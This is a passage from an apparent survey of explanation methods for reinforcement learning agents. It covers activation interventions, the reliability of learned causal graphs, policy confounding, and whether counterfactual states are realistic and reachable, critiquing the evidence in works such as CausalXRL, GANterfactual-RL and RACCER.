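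Patching uses values the network really produces, but can still combine them in ways it never would. This may partly explain why the action changed in the 11% of mazes where the cheese had not moved. Different replacement values can also lead to different conclusions about the same network. *The Weight of Silence* (2026), which studies a network's hidden reasoning about chess, cites evidence of this and therefore uses six types of intervention.

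### Dormant pathways

Adding a vector can also change an agent's actions through a part of the network that plays no role in normal behaviour. Suppose the corridor robot's network has a third unit, h₃, that is 0 on every real input, and the robot takes the long route if h₁ + h₃ is above 0.5. The reading along the direction that combines h₂ and h₃ is h₂ + h₃, which matches the lamp perfectly. Adding 1 to both units when the lamp is dark makes the robot take the long route. This direction both predicts and steers behaviour, even though the robot's decisions on real inputs depend only on h₁.

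Testing random vectors doesn't rule this out, since a random vector may have less influence on the dormant unit. Patching whole units does rule it out, because if we copy h₂ and h₃ from a run with the lamp lit, h₃ remains 0 and the route doesn't change. Ablation also helps, because removing a dormant unit has no effect on normal behaviour. The objection is therefore weaker against the experiments that swapped whole channels in the maze network and whole squares in Leela than against those that added vectors. It is also weaker against the finding that erasing the path channels makes the Sokoban agent fail.

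A probe trained only to predict is unlikely to rely on a unit that never varies, so the danger is greater when researchers search for a vector that changes behaviour. But ordinary probes have a related weakness. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the Sokoban probes from their own earlier work gave weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan, as well as to those that store it, and they say this is why editing the path channels worked better. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a review, similarly warns that steering can activate an unintended, correlated feature.

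### Components that back each other up

Conversely, a component can matter even when editing it alone has no effect. Suppose the robot took the long route whenever h₁ or h₂ was 1. If both were 1, setting either one to 0 would change nothing, because the other would still produce the long route. Neither robot passed the but-for test in the example of the two spills for the same reason. *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026) cites work showing that ranking components one at a time can miss those whose importance depends on others.

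Trained agents contain this kind of redundancy. The Sokoban agent has 20 box-movement channels for four directions, partly because extra channels let plans spread across the board faster. In the maze network, editing all 11 cheese channels redirected the agent only slightly better than editing one. Moving the actual cheese worked better than either, so Mini and colleagues concluded that the network also tracks the cheese in places they had not found.

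Researchers usually address this by editing components in groups, as Taufeeque and colleagues did with the path channels. But they can't test every group, since 96 channels already form 4,560 pairs, so they have to guess which ones belong together. The low scores in the first Sokoban study may also be underestimates. Editing along the agent-direction probe's vector changed the action in at most 20.7% of cases, but later edits to the agent-movement channels themselves changed it in 53.2%. Even that figure is probably too low, because the test included moves on which the agent was pushing a box, and these channels matter only when it isn't.

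## Whether hand-drawn or learned causal graphs can be trusted

Explaining an agent's action by its effects requires a causal graph of the environment. Unless researchers wrote the simulator, they must draw this graph by hand or learn it from data. By contrast, researchers who edit a neural network's activations can read the network's causal graph from its code.

Madumal and colleagues drew their StarCraft II graph by hand. Someone drawing a graph can forget an arrow, and the equations will then omit that influence however much data there is. They can also add a false arrow, and a regression may still give it a large coefficient. But experts also know things that are hard to learn from data. Anyone who has read a game's rules knows that workers collect money, but two methods that learn graphs from recorded play missed rules this basic.

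### Testing for dependence

Yu and colleagues divide the variables into inputs, which describe the current state and action, and outputs, which describe the next state and other results, such as a crash. Arrows can run only from inputs to outputs. An input is a direct cause of an output if the two remain dependent given all the other inputs.

The last condition is necessary because the policy links the inputs to each other. Suppose a spacecraft fires its engine harder near the ground. Height and fuel use are then correlated, but at any given throttle, knowing the height doesn't help predict fuel use, so the rule correctly leaves out the arrow from height to fuel use.

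Yu and colleagues prove that their rule identifies the right arrows, whatever policy produced the data, under two assumptions. One is that the outputs vary independently once the inputs are fixed. This fails when a single random event affects two outputs. For example, the corridor robot slips with probability 0.8 on a wet short route. If a slip both damages the parcel and makes it late, a model that draws the two outcomes independently predicts that a damaged parcel will arrive on time in 16% of runs (0.8 × 0.2), which never happens.

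The other assumption, faithfulness, is that variables are independent only where the graph's structure makes them so, not by coincidence. *When causation does not imply correlation* (Kennaway, 2015) summarizes it as "no causation without correlation".

The resulting graph covers all actions at once. To find out which arrows operate under a particular action, Yu and colleagues fit a small network for each output and read its attention weights. The weight of state variable i is

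αᵢ = exp(kᵢ · q) / (1 + Σ exp(kₘ · q))

where q depends on the action, kᵢ is a list of numbers learned for that variable, and the sum runs over all the output's causes in the state. An arrow counts as active if its weight exceeds a threshold. For the corridor robot's return, the floor should have a high weight under the short route and almost none under the long one. These weights are not effect sizes, because the network multiplies each of them by another learned quantity that may be small.

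In a simple environment with a known graph and deliberately misleading correlations, the method recovered 99.3% of the action-specific dependencies correctly. Learning a separate graph for each action recovered 97.0%, and attention weights without the dependence tests recovered 90.0%. In a StarCraft II task, attention weights alone also produced the false explanation that the number of supply depots naturally grows with time.

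The StarCraft II graph learned with the dependence tests included several real rules, such as that barracks require a supply depot and produce marines. But it had no arrow from workers to money, which Yu and colleagues attribute to the agent's failure to explore building more workers. The same model generated practice games for training the agent. An agent that practises in games where extra workers earn nothing has little reason to build them, so its later play would probably leave the same gap in the data.

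In a lunar landing task, the method found no causes for the lander coming to rest. Yu and colleagues infer that resting was not an important consideration in the agent's policy. They also mention a more cautious reading, that the policy gave too few opportunities to discover what makes the lander rest.

### When a real cause leaves no trace

Trained agents can routinely make a real influence disappear from the data. This undermines the standard defence of faithfulness, which Yu and colleagues cite, that such a disappearance would take an extremely unlikely coincidence.

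Suppose we apply the dependence rule to the corridor robot's logs, with floor, lamp and route as inputs and the return as output. While the bulb works, the floor never varies once we know the lamp, so the logs can't show any further dependence between floor and return, and the rule drops the arrow between them. In the finished robot's logs, the lamp also fixes the route, so the rule drops the route's arrow too. The return is left with no causes, although it is 7 on wet days and 10 on dry ones.

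Random exploration would restore the route's arrow to the graph, but the floor's arrow can't be detected until the lamp doesn't match the state of the floor. If half of all days are wet and the lamp fails on 2% of those, that mismatch occurs on only about ten days in 1,000.

An agent can also create such correlations itself, which Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023), in *Bad Habits*, call policy confounding. In their maze, a green or purple signal at the start indicates which of two goals gives a reward of +1 instead of −1. The trained agent takes one path after a green signal and another after a purple one, so its location soon reveals what the signal was. In its records, reaching the green goal always earns +1. If someone placed the agent there by force, the reward could be +1 or −1. Formally, a description Φ of the state is confounded if, for some state and action a,

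R(Φ, a) ≠ R(do(Φ), a)

or if the same mismatch appears in the predicted next state. Here "do" marks an intervention.

A dependence test on these records would indicate that the signal doesn't matter once we know the location. That is false of the maze, but it is true of the trained agents, which stopped using the signal and could no longer choose the correct goal when ice pushed them onto the other path. An arrow can therefore belong in a graph of the environment but not in a graph of the agent's policy.

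Agents that learned from their last 100,000 experiences coped with the ice, while agents that kept only the last 10,000 got worse. Replacing 20% of actions with random ones also prevented the problem in this maze, but not in another where the agent had to fetch a key. Both remedies should also help anyone learning a graph, although random actions may not reach every relevant situation. *Breaking Habits* (Suau, 2025) shows that training with the advantage function, which scores an action relative to what the agent expects in that state, also reduces policy confounding. This improves the agent but doesn't by itself add the missing cases to its records.

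Agents that keep something steady pose another difficulty. Kennaway simulates a controller with output O, which tries to hold a quantity P at a target R despite a disturbance D:

dO/dt = k(R − P)
P = O + D

One can think of O as heating, P as room temperature and D as the weather. Heating directly affects temperature, but their correlation is 0.002 because the controller removes almost all variation in temperature. The weather also directly affects temperature, with a correlation of 0.043. Heating and weather have a correlation of −0.999, although the weather affects heating only through temperature. More data or slightly different parameters don't remove this pattern.

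Many reinforcement learning tasks, including pole balancing and insulin dosing, are control tasks of this kind. The dependence rule is less vulnerable than simple correlation, because when the weather is the same, more heating still means a higher temperature. But if nobody recorded the weather, the rule could easily miss the arrow from heating to temperature.

### Estimating effects from replays

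*CausalXRL* avoids dependence tests. It learns a graph of strategic features, such as the number of barracks or enemy workers in the strategy game MicroRTS, in four steps:

1. Replay games by a trained agent and record the features whenever one changes.
2. For each ordered pair of features, fit a model that predicts the next change in one from the current value of the other and the remaining features. The models are Bayesian additive regression trees, which add up many small decision trees and give a range of plausible predictions.
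3. Compare the predictions when the suspected cause is at its average and when it is one standard deviation higher.
4. Draw an arrow if the middle 95% of the estimated differences lies entirely above or entirely below zero.

The differences are causal effects only if the recorded features include every common cause of the suspected cause and its effect, an assumption called conditional ignorability. *CausalXRL* justifies this assumption by stating that the features include all relevant state variables.

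To evaluate the graphs, its authors used them to predict the agent's actions. The table shows the percentage predicted correctly.

| Environment | Features | Linear model | Decision tree | CausalXRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 4 | 88.5 | 94.1 | 91.4 |
| LunarLander | 8 | 81.3 | 85.1 | 88.7 |
| PongDuel | 12 | 81.5 | 88.3 | 90.2 |
| MicroRTS-Lite | 14 | 75.3 | 80.3 | 86.0 |

The method beats the decision tree on every task except CartPole, the simplest. However, the test data included only moments whose graph had an arrow into the action, so these figures don't show how often the graph offers no explanation. The method also built the MicroRTS-Lite graph in 0.5 seconds, compared with 20.9 seconds for PC and 7.4 seconds for FCI, two standard algorithms based on dependence tests. Neither result shows that the arrows are correct, since a feature can predict an action without causing it.

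Eight experienced strategy-game players also tried the system. They correctly answered all eight questions about what would happen next when they had its graphs, but four of eight without them, when they used earlier game states and a standard measure of each feature's importance. The paper calls this evidence exploratory. One sample question was which type of unit an increase in enemy "Heavy" units would affect first, which is close to what the graph's arrows show. The players generally rated the explanations highly, but experts may like a graph because it matches their beliefs, so their approval doesn't show whether those beliefs are right.

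The game's rules provide a stricter check. In MicroRTS, only bases produce workers and only barracks produce Heavy units. Yet tightening the criterion for an arrow from 90% to the standard 95% removed the arrows from the agent's base to its workers and from the enemy's barracks to its Heavy units. The number of bases probably varies too little for the data to show its effect. At 99%, the graph also lost the arrows in both directions between the agent's Heavy and Ranged units, which the paper had used as a main example of a strategic trade-off.

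The estimated strengths of the arrows kept in the graph should also be treated with caution. *Challenges in Statistics* (2025) warns that using the same data to find a graph and to estimate its effects invalidates the usual confidence intervals. CausalXRL uses the same fitted models for both. Because it keeps only estimates far enough from zero, the ones it reports will tend to be too large in magnitude. Estimating the effects from a separate set of games would fix this.

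The paper presents its graphs as surrogates for the policy's behaviour, so the trade-off between Heavy and Ranged units may only reflect this agent's tendency to build one instead of the other. A different agent playing by the same rules might not show that pattern.

### Hidden common causes

The first section's clinic, where doctors chose treatments by age, is an example of hidden confounding, in which an unrecorded variable affects both an action and its result. da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning*, express the problem with two formulas, where u is the hidden variable:

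E[R | s, a] = Σ E[R | s, a, u] · P(u | s, a)
E[R | s, do(a)] = Σ E[R | s, a, u] · P(u | s)

The first is the average reward among cases where someone chose action a, and the second is the average reward if everyone had to take it. They can differ when the choice of action is statistically related to u, as treatment was to age at the clinic.

A trained agent's decisions should be easier to study than a doctor's, because the agent's action depends only on its observations, its memory and perhaps a random draw. If an analyst records all the observations and memory, no hidden factor can influence both the action and its result. But a graph must have far fewer variables to be readable. A MicroRTS state contains 16 × 16 × 27 = 6,912 numbers, which CausalXRL reduces to features such as unit counts. Suppose an enemy force near the agent's base makes the agent build Ranged units and also kills its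 workers. If the graph leaves out positions, building Ranged units may appear to kill workers.

As the paper describes it, CausalXRL's model for predicting the change in a feature also omits that feature's current value. A player with no Heavy units can't lose any, and a player with many probably has more barracks. The current number of Heavy units is therefore a likely common cause.

Adjusting for more variables can introduce bias. *Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2023) distinguishes confounding from selection bias, which arises when an analyst holds fixed a common effect of two variables. Suppose an alarm sounds only when the floor is wet or the robot's battery is low. Wet floors and low batteries may be unrelated overall, but on days when the alarm sounds, a dry floor always means a low battery. Engineers who study only failed episodes can find false connections in the same way.

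More data of the same kind often helps little. *CasualSynth* (2026) ran the PC algorithm on data from a known graph. Increasing the sample from 1,000 to 10,000 reduced wrong or missing arrows only from 12 to 9, and the remaining errors were in the same two parts of the graph. Results on real data can be worse. *Where Causal Discovery Breaks on Real Data* (Jonnalagedda, Baidya and colleagues, 2026) tested discovery methods on financial records. When used to rank the possible effects of each action, the methods recovered fewer true effects than simple correlations between pairs of variables over time. For 40 of 71 actions, interventions were too rare to reveal an effect of a tenth of a standard deviation.

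Algorithms often learn causal graphs more effectively when they can use data from interventions instead of observations alone. In the benchmark *CausalArena* (2026), GIES and IGSP, which can use interventional data, scored higher on all ten kinds of graph than PC, LiNGAM and NOTEARS, which use only observations.

### Disturbing the agent's actions

Kekić and colleagues generate interventional data by adding a small amount of random noise to each of the agent's actions before the environment receives it. Since a computer draws this noise at random, no hidden variable can influence both the noise and the reward.

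Their method, nonlinear targeted causal reduction, doesn't produce a graph of the whole environment. It compresses an episode's states and actions into a single number Z that should explain the total reward Y. One learned function, τ, computes Z from the episode. Another, ω, converts the disturbances to the actions into an equivalent disturbance to Z. In the simplified model, Y is a linear function of Z plus noise. Training minimises the consistency loss

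L = average over disturbances i of D(P_τ⁽ⁱ⁾(Y, Z) ‖ P_H^(ω(i))(Y, Z))

where D measures the difference between two probability distributions. To get the first, one disturbs the real agent and then summarises what happens. To get the second, one disturbs the summary directly. If the loss is low, the simplified model responds to disturbances much as the full system does. A second loss keeps Z close to a normal distribution, because a flexible τ can otherwise reduce the first loss by giving Z a strange distribution with several peaks.

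The researchers applied this to an agent that swings a pendulum upright. They disturbed the first 75 of 200 steps, using 100,000 sets of disturbances with 100 episodes each. The method showed that the agent earned more when the pendulum started at the bottom right and swung clockwise than when it started at the bottom left and swung counterclockwise. The pendulum's physics and the distribution of starting positions are symmetrical, so this bias must come from the policy. An expert's graph of the physics would not have revealed it, and an earlier, linear version of the method missed it.

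For a second pendulum agent, the method found that pushing more in the negative direction would increase the reward. In recordings, this agent let the pendulum tip over near the top and then swung it through a full circle to recover.

Kekić and colleagues also prove that if a perfect summary exists, it is the only one, apart from rescaling Z or adding a constant. The proof requires that:

- noise adds to the variables instead of interacting with them;
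- the noise in states and actions is independent of the noise in rewards, and its distribution has a Fourier transform that is never zero;
- Z has some effect on Y;
- the summary is exact for every possible disturbance, however large.

No experiment can meet the last condition. The researchers conjecture that if the disturbances cover only a limited range, infinitely many summaries can reduce the consistency loss to zero. Large disturbances would also change the behaviour the researchers want to explain, so they chose a strength at which performance just began to suffer. The proof therefore doesn't guarantee the pendulum results, and the direct comparison of rewards for the two starting sides is better evidence for the clockwise bias.

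It also matters what the researchers disturbed. In their table tennis task, the method indicated that the robot had more trouble with balls that bounced near the net, and the positions of 400 missed balls were consistent with this. But the researchers disturbed only the robot's actions and not the ball, so this result shows only a correlation between where the ball bounced and low rewards.

### Loops and the choice of variables

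Causal graphs usually can't contain loops, but games and control tasks have many of them. For example, more workers bring in more money, which pays for more workers. Yu and colleagues avoid the problem by giving each variable separate nodes for the current and next steps, so the current number of workers and the current amount of money can each affect the other at the next step.

CausalXRL also predicts later changes from current values, but it displays each feature only once, so its graphs show loops. One expert at first struggled to understand the loop between Heavy and Ranged units, but recognised it as a trade-off after the experimenter helped. Kekić and colleagues' framework allows loops as long as the equations have exactly one solution for almost every setting of the noise.

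All three methods need people to choose the variables. Yu and colleagues reduced hundreds of StarCraft II variables to six and name this requirement as a weakness. Kekić and colleagues replaced the pendulum's coordinates with its angle. CausalXRL has a detailed procedure in which experts propose features independently, debate them while looking at recorded games, and vote. The score of a feature is

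S = Σ cᵢvᵢ / Σ cᵢ

where vᵢ is 1 if expert i accepts it and 0 otherwise, and cᵢ is that expert's confidence. One criterion for keeping a feature is that it plausibly affects behaviour or outcomes. The experts' beliefs about causes therefore influence the graph before any learning begins.

Even a network built for causal explanation can depend on concepts that people chose. *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (Rountree, Verma and colleagues, 2026) adds a layer of named concepts to a trained network, and the input can affect the new output only through those concepts. This rules out hidden common causes of the concepts and the output. But for an aircraft-control agent, people chose the four concepts: lead pursuit, lag pursuit, climb and dive.

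A poorly chosen variable may not have a well-defined effect. Suppose the corridor robot's graph has one variable, "hazard", for both puddles and boxes. The effect of setting it to 1 depends on whether we pour water on the floor or put a box there, so no single arrow from hazard to return can be right.

### Tests that would expose a wrong graph

A causal model can predict well even with the wrong arrows. For example, a model that confused the corridor robot's lamp with the floor would predict well until the bulb failed. Islam, Barua and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Agent Interactions through their Causal Behavior and Counterfactuals*, learned a structural causal model that closely approximates how a simulated mobile network changes. That accuracy is useful, but it doesn't show that the model's arrows are right.

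Some tests of a causal graph need only existing data. A graph implies that certain variables are independent once we know others. *Toward Falsifying Causal Graphs Using a Permutation-Based Test* (2023) counts how many of these implications the data violate, then repeats the count with the graph's variables shuffled. If an expert's graph does no better than the shuffled versions, there is little reason to trust it. The test is much better at finding missing arrows than unnecessary ones, because a graph with an arrow between every pair of variables implies no independence for the data to violate.

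Yu and colleagues' proof suggests another test, which is to compare graphs learned from two different agents in the same environment. The graphs should match, because the environment's arrows don't depend on the policy. If an arrow appears in only one graph, either the data were insufficient or an assumption failed. This wouldn't be a fair test of CausalXRL, because its arrows partly reflect the agent's policy and should change when the policy does.

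The most direct test of a causal graph is to intervene on a suspected cause, including where the graph has no arrow from it to the effect. To test a graph without an arrow from floor to return, we can disconnect the corridor robot's lamp, wet the floor and force the robot to take the short route. If the floor had no effect, the return would be 10 every time. With the floor wet, however, five runs would include at least one slip with probability 1 − 0.2⁵, or 99.97%. To test for the arrow missing from the StarCraft II graph, we could restore a saved game, add some workers and compare later income with that of an unchanged copy.

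CausalXRL reports one intervention of this kind. Its graph implied that giving the agent more Heavy units would reduce the number of enemy Heavy units, and in a simulation, one of the added units did destroy an enemy Heavy. A single success is weak evidence for an average effect. Repeating the test from many saved states, both for arrows the graph includes and for arrows it omits, would show how often the graph is wrong.

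Such experiments can be too dangerous outside a simulator, for example when an agent controls a patient's insulin. *Causal Discovery Grounding and the Naturalness Assumption* (2026) proposes tuning a discovery method on similar problems where randomised trials have already provided the answers. A method that recovers the known effects in several simulated patients would deserve more trust with a real patient, provided the simulations include the hidden influences that matter in practice.

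## Whether counterfactual states are realistic and reachable

Methods that show an altered state need no causal graph, so they don't inherit a graph's errors. But the altered state may be one that the environment would never produce, or one that the agent could never get to from where it is. The word "realistic" often covers several of these problems at once. One can check five things separately:

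- Validity: does the agent choose the desired action in the altered state?
- Proximity: how little does the state differ from the original?
- Appearance: would a person take it for a genuine state?
- Plausibility: does it obey the rules of the environment?
- Reachability: could the agent get there, and in how many steps?

Suppose the corridor robot takes the short route on a dry morning with a dark lamp, and a user asks what would make it take the long route. There are three ways to alter the two features:

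| Altered state | Changes the action? | Features changed | Possible with a working lamp? | Could the robot get there? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp lit, floor dry | Yes | 1 | No | No |
| Lamp dark, floor wet | No | 1 | No | No |
| Lamp lit, floor wet | Yes | 2 | Yes | Only by waiting for the floor to get wet |

All three states would look real in a photograph. A search for the smallest change that alters the robot's decision returns the first state, which never occurs while the lamp is working. If the search is limited to states that follow the rules, it returns the last one, which changes two things at once and so doesn't show whether the robot responds to the lamp or the floor.

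### Telling generated frames from real ones

Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, tested how realistic their generated frames looked to 30 people who were not experts in machine learning. After playing Space Invaders for five minutes, each person rated 30 frames from 1 ("completely fake") to 6 ("completely real"). Ten frames came from the game (average rating 4.97), ten from the researchers' generator (4.00) and ten from a stripped-down version of the generator (1.93).

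The difference between real and generated frames was not significant (p = 0.458), but this is weak evidence that the two look alike, because the gap was almost a full point and the sample was only 30 people. Participants also rated the real frames a point below the maximum, so five minutes of play had not made them very confident judges.

In Seaquest, a game in which the player steers a submarine, the same generator once produced a frame with two submarines, although no frame in its training data had two. Any player would notice that error, but generative models also tend to omit small objects such as bullets, and a Space Invaders frame with a missing bullet looks normal.

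The agent's reaction to a counterfactual image cannot replace human judgement of whether the image looks realistic. Olson and colleagues warn that an agent can assign a high probability to the desired action in an image that people immediately recognise as fake.

### Measuring validity, proximity and speed

*GANterfactual-RL* compares its generator with Olson's older one using measures that a computer can calculate. Validity is the share of images that make the agent choose the target action. The other two measures of quality are

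proximity = 1 − ‖s − s′‖₁ / (255 · N)
sparsity = 1 − ‖s − s′‖₀ / N

where N is the number of colour values in the frame, each between 0 and 255. The first formula adds up the sizes of all the differences, and the second only counts how many values changed. In each cell of the table, the newer generator's result comes first.

| Agent | Validity (%) | Proximity | Sparsity | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
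| Pacman, blue-ghost | 59 / 28 | 0.997 / 0.992 | 0.73 / 0.33 | 0.011 / 0.085 |
| Pacman, power-pill | 49 / 20 | 0.997 / 0.993 | 0.70 / 0.32 | 0.011 / 0.566 |
| Pacman, fear-ghosts | 46 / 20 | 0.995 / 0.992 | 0.45 / 0.32 | 0.013 / 0.020 |
| Space Invaders, normal | 70 / 18 | 0.998 / 0.995 | 0.97 / 0.89 | 0.011 / 6.180 |
| Space Invaders, flawed | 53 / 17 | 0.998 / 0.995 | 0.96 / 0.94 | 0.011 / 0.020 |

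The newer generator performs best in every comparison. It is faster because it produces an image in a single pass, while the older method searches step by step for suitable action probabilities.

For four of the five agents, the older method's validity was about what chance would produce. The Pacman agents have five actions and the Space Invaders agents have six, so images that made them act at random would hit the target 20% and 17% of the time, respectively.

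The proximity scores are not very informative, because most of an Atari frame is background. Deleting a ghost that covers 0.5% of the frame gives a proximity of at least 0.995, and brightening every pixel by one level out of 255, which nobody would notice, gives 0.996. Sparsity distinguishes these cases (0.995 for the missing ghost and 0 for the brightened frame), but neither score measures whether a frame is possible under the game's rules, and a frame with two Pacmans could score well on everything in the table.

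### Close in features but far apart in play

Researchers took proximity from work on classifiers, where a typical user is a rejected loan applicant who wants to know the smallest change that would get the loan approved. A small change is usually easier to make, so proximity is a rough measure of how attainable the alternative is. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* argues that this measure is unreliable in sequential tasks, where states change only through actions and events. Two nearly identical states can be many steps apart, or have no path between them.

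In the survey's example, a user is given a chess position and asks when moving a piece from c4 to c8 would be the best move. An existing algorithm, FACE, links recorded examples into a graph and searches for an answer along paths where examples are dense, which is meant to keep its answers realistic. It returned a position that closely resembles the original but cannot be reached from it by legal moves.

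"Realistic" has no agreed meaning for counterfactual states. Some methods for classifiers measure the distance from the counterfactual to the nearest training example, while others measure how many examples lie along the path from the original input to the counterfactual. A reinforcement learning agent has no fixed training set to compare with. The states it visits could be used instead, but they leave out states it would visit only if it had a different goal.

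Whether a state is reachable also depends on whether the user is asking about the past or the future. In chess, a pawn can't move backwards, so once it has advanced, a position with that pawn still on its starting square can no longer be reached. But that position might have arisen if the player had moved a different piece. It can explain what would have had to be different, but it is useless as advice. Psychologists call statements about what could still happen "prefactual", and according to the survey, neither of the two image generators distinguishes them from counterfactual ones.

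### Searching through actions

Gajcin and Dusparic (2024), in *RACCER*, search for a sequence of actions that leads to a suitable state, instead of searching for the state directly. They give each sequence three scores, and lower is better for all of them:

- Reachability is the number of actions in the sequence.
- Fidelity is 1 minus the probability that the agent would take all of those actions.
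- Stochastic certainty is 1 minus the probability that the agent chooses the target action at the end, given that chance events may interfere on the way.

The second score is there because a reachable state can still misrepresent the agent. In the paper's example, an agent needs a key to open a door. "It would have gone to the door if it had picked up the red key" is misleading if the agent prefers the blue key. Gajcin and Dusparic estimate the agent's probabilities from its action values:

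p(a) = exp Q(s, a) / Σ exp Q(s, b)

where the sum runs over all available actions b. Three actions with a probability of 0.5 each give a fidelity score of 1 − 0.5³ = 0.875, and six give 0.984. Long sequences therefore usually lose twice, once for their length and once for their improbability.

The method adds the three scores, with adjustable weights, and looks for the state with the lowest total. It uses a tree search much like the one Triantafyllou and Radanovic used to find causes. The tree starts from the original state and grows for 300 rounds. In each round, the search tries every available action at a promising or rarely explored state and scores the resulting states. At the end, it discards every state in which the agent doesn't choose the target action and returns the remaining state with the lowest total.

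Every state in the tree comes from running the environment, so it obeys the rules and is reachable. However, as Saulières points out, the method needs access to the environment's dynamics. The fidelity score also requires action values, which many agents don't compute.

### How the search compares with a generator

Gajcin and Dusparic tested RACCER and GANterfactual-RL in two small environments. In the first, an agent on a 5 × 5 grid has to shoot a dragon, but trees and walls block its line of fire and can reappear after the agent chops them down. In the second, Frozen Lake, the agent crosses a grid and sometimes fails to move off icy squares.

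| Measure | Dragon, generator | Dragon, RACCER | Lake, generator | Lake, RACCER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered (%) | 100 | 75.4 | 100 | 80.75 |
| Plausible answers (%) | 76 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Valid answers (%) | 58 | 100 | 46 | 100 |
| Reachability score (0 is best) | 0.98 | 0.13 | 1.0 | 0.15 |
| Certainty score (0 is best) | 0.99 | 0.18 | 1.0 | 0.08 |

RACCER's perfect scores follow from its design, since it discards invalid states and searches only within the environment. A fairer comparison is the share of all questions that got a valid answer. RACCER still leads on this measure, but by less, with 75% against the generator's 58% in the dragon task and 81% against 46% in the lake task. The generator's reachability scores are near the maximum, which is the worst score, because any state that a depth-limited search did not find received the maximum. The search almost never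 found the generator's states, but some may have been reachable by longer routes.

Many of RACCER's missing answers are also reasonable. Of the 123 unanswered questions about the dragon, 80 concerned actions that the trained agent would never take, such as moving left when the dragon is in the rightmost column. For these questions, giving no answer is better than generating a picture. In the other 43 cases, or 8.6% of all questions about the dragon, the search missed an answer that existed. On the lake, it did so in 5 of 400 cases.

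Neither method works well for every badly trained agent. For agents with a tenth of the usual training, the share of the generator's dragon states that were plausible fell from 76% to 47%, and the share of its lake states that were valid fell from 46% to 20%. RACCER's counterfactuals stayed valid, but on the lake it found them for only 43.5% of questions.

In a user study, 58 people saw the generator's states and 63 saw RACCER's. Each participant studied ten states for each of two dragon-hunting agents and then predicted what the agent would do in ten new ones. The RACCER group got 76.2% right and the other group 70.9% (p = 0.0185). When asked which agent would finish with less effort or more quickly, the groups scored 53% and 59%. These scores were close to guessing and did not differ significantly. Participants rated RACCER's explanations as more useful, detailed and complete, but they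 did not find them significantly more actionable, even though the main reason for wanting reachable states is to give advice.

I would not attribute the five-point gain in prediction to reachability.

Gajcin and Dusparic selected cases with realistic counterfactual states, so plausibility probably doesn't explain the gain either. Validity might, because the agent often wouldn't take the labelled action in the generator's states. Someone who studies a state labelled "shoot" in which the agent wouldn't shoot learns something false about the agent.

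### Bicycles and the price of plausibility

Gajcin and colleagues compare the generator with three versions of RACCER on a bike-sharing task. The original version uses tree search. The other two, RACCER-Advance and RACCER-Rewind, use an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly recombines and alters the best action sequences found so far. RACCER-Advance looks for states the agent could still reach, while RACCER-Rewind changes the agent's recent actions to find states it could have been in by now.

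All four methods answered 99% of questions about 100 important states, with almost equal proximity scores (0.557 to 0.567). The generator scored highest, even though it changed 69% of the features on average and the tree search changed only 31%. Many small changes can add up to the same distance as a few large ones, but a user would find a few large changes much easier to read.

The generator's plausibility of 82% is probably an overestimate. The test checked only that no station held more bikes than its capacity, lent more than its capacity, or had a shortage as large as its capacity. A state that added 20 bikes to the system would pass if the stations had room for them. The searches don't require anyone to list the rules, but they can take minutes per answer, and the researchers had to modify the simulator so that it could restart from any state. In *Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations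 for Reinforcement Learning*, Gajcin (2025) reports the same trade-off, with more realistic explanations but difficulty handling large numbers of possible actions. The bike agent has about 250 possible actions, each combining a source, a destination and a number of bikes.

### "Even if" explanations

A semifactual explanation describes a different state in which the agent would still have taken the same action. For example, a bank might tell an applicant that it would have refused the loan even if their salary had been twice as high. A large difference makes the explanation more useful, since an applicant learns nothing from hearing that a salary one euro higher would also have led to a refusal. *Semifactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Gajcin, Jeromela and Dusparic, 2024) adapts the search through actions to find such states. The method favours states that are a few steps away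 and likely under the agent's policy, but that involve unlikely events or a real chance that the action would have changed.

One experiment compared two versions of the search with S-GEN, a method for classifiers that looks for large differences in features. On the frozen lake, S-GEN's states differed most from the original (12.0, against 5.2 and 8.1 for the searches). But their fidelity score, where lower is better, was 0.97, against 0.14 and 0.17 for the searches, so the agent would hardly ever have gone to those states.

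Ninety people then each used one of the three kinds of explanation to learn to predict an agent's actions. They got 77.6% and 75.0% right with the two searches and 68.6% with S-GEN. The differences were not significant, but with about 30 people per group, the study could easily have missed a real difference. Every group received explanations, so the study can't show whether semifactuals help at all. Psychologists have found that "even if" statements make an outcome seem more inevitable and are more convincing, which is a reason to check semifactual explanations carefully.

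For the corridor robot on a wet morning, the most informative semifactual is that it would have taken the long route even if the floor had been dry, as long as the lamp was lit. If the lamp works correctly, a search through the environment would never find a state where the floor is dry and the lamp is lit.

### The case for impossible states

*STACHE* (2025) deliberately does not require the states it examines to be reachable, because it aims to probe the policy in situations that normal episodes may never produce. Its algorithm changes one feature of the state by one unit at a time and checks the policy's action, searching outwards until the action changes. It returns a region of states in which the agent acts the same way, together with the nearest states outside it.

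Changing one feature at a time shows that only the lamp affects the corridor robot's decision. Plausible states could not have shown this, because the lamp and the floor always change together under the rules. But those rules can fail if the bulb blows, and someone will then need to know what the robot responds to.

In Olson and colleagues' experiment with the agent that couldn't see its own cannon, imperfect generated frames close to the original state also helped participants more than real frames did. The share of participants who identified the flawed agent rose from 57% to 90% with generated frames. With the most similar real frames, it went from 63% to 47%, a drop that was not significant. The real frames were plausible, but even a record of 25 million frames often contained nothing close to the state in question, and some of the frames shown came from a game that had restarted.

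The argument has limits, because training doesn't determine how a network responds to two submarines. Its response may be accidental, as with activations that no real input would produce. Lighting the lamp above a dry floor is a milder case, since it combines two values that each appeared in training, but not together.

Counterfactuals meant as advice, however, are useful only if someone can bring about the states they describe. Whether a state is reachable depends on who will act. RACCER measures reachability by the agent's actions, but an operator can light the lamp by hand and the robot can't. Prediction is an intermediate case, because examples from normal play should help people predict the agent's behavior in normal play, but impossible states may help them predict its failures.

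### An experiment that could settle it

None of these user studies varies one property while keeping the others fixed. A better study would show one group reachable counterfactual states, a second group plausible but unreachable ones, a third group impossible ones, and a fourth group none. The researchers would run the agent on every state to confirm that the state is valid, and would match the three kinds for proximity.

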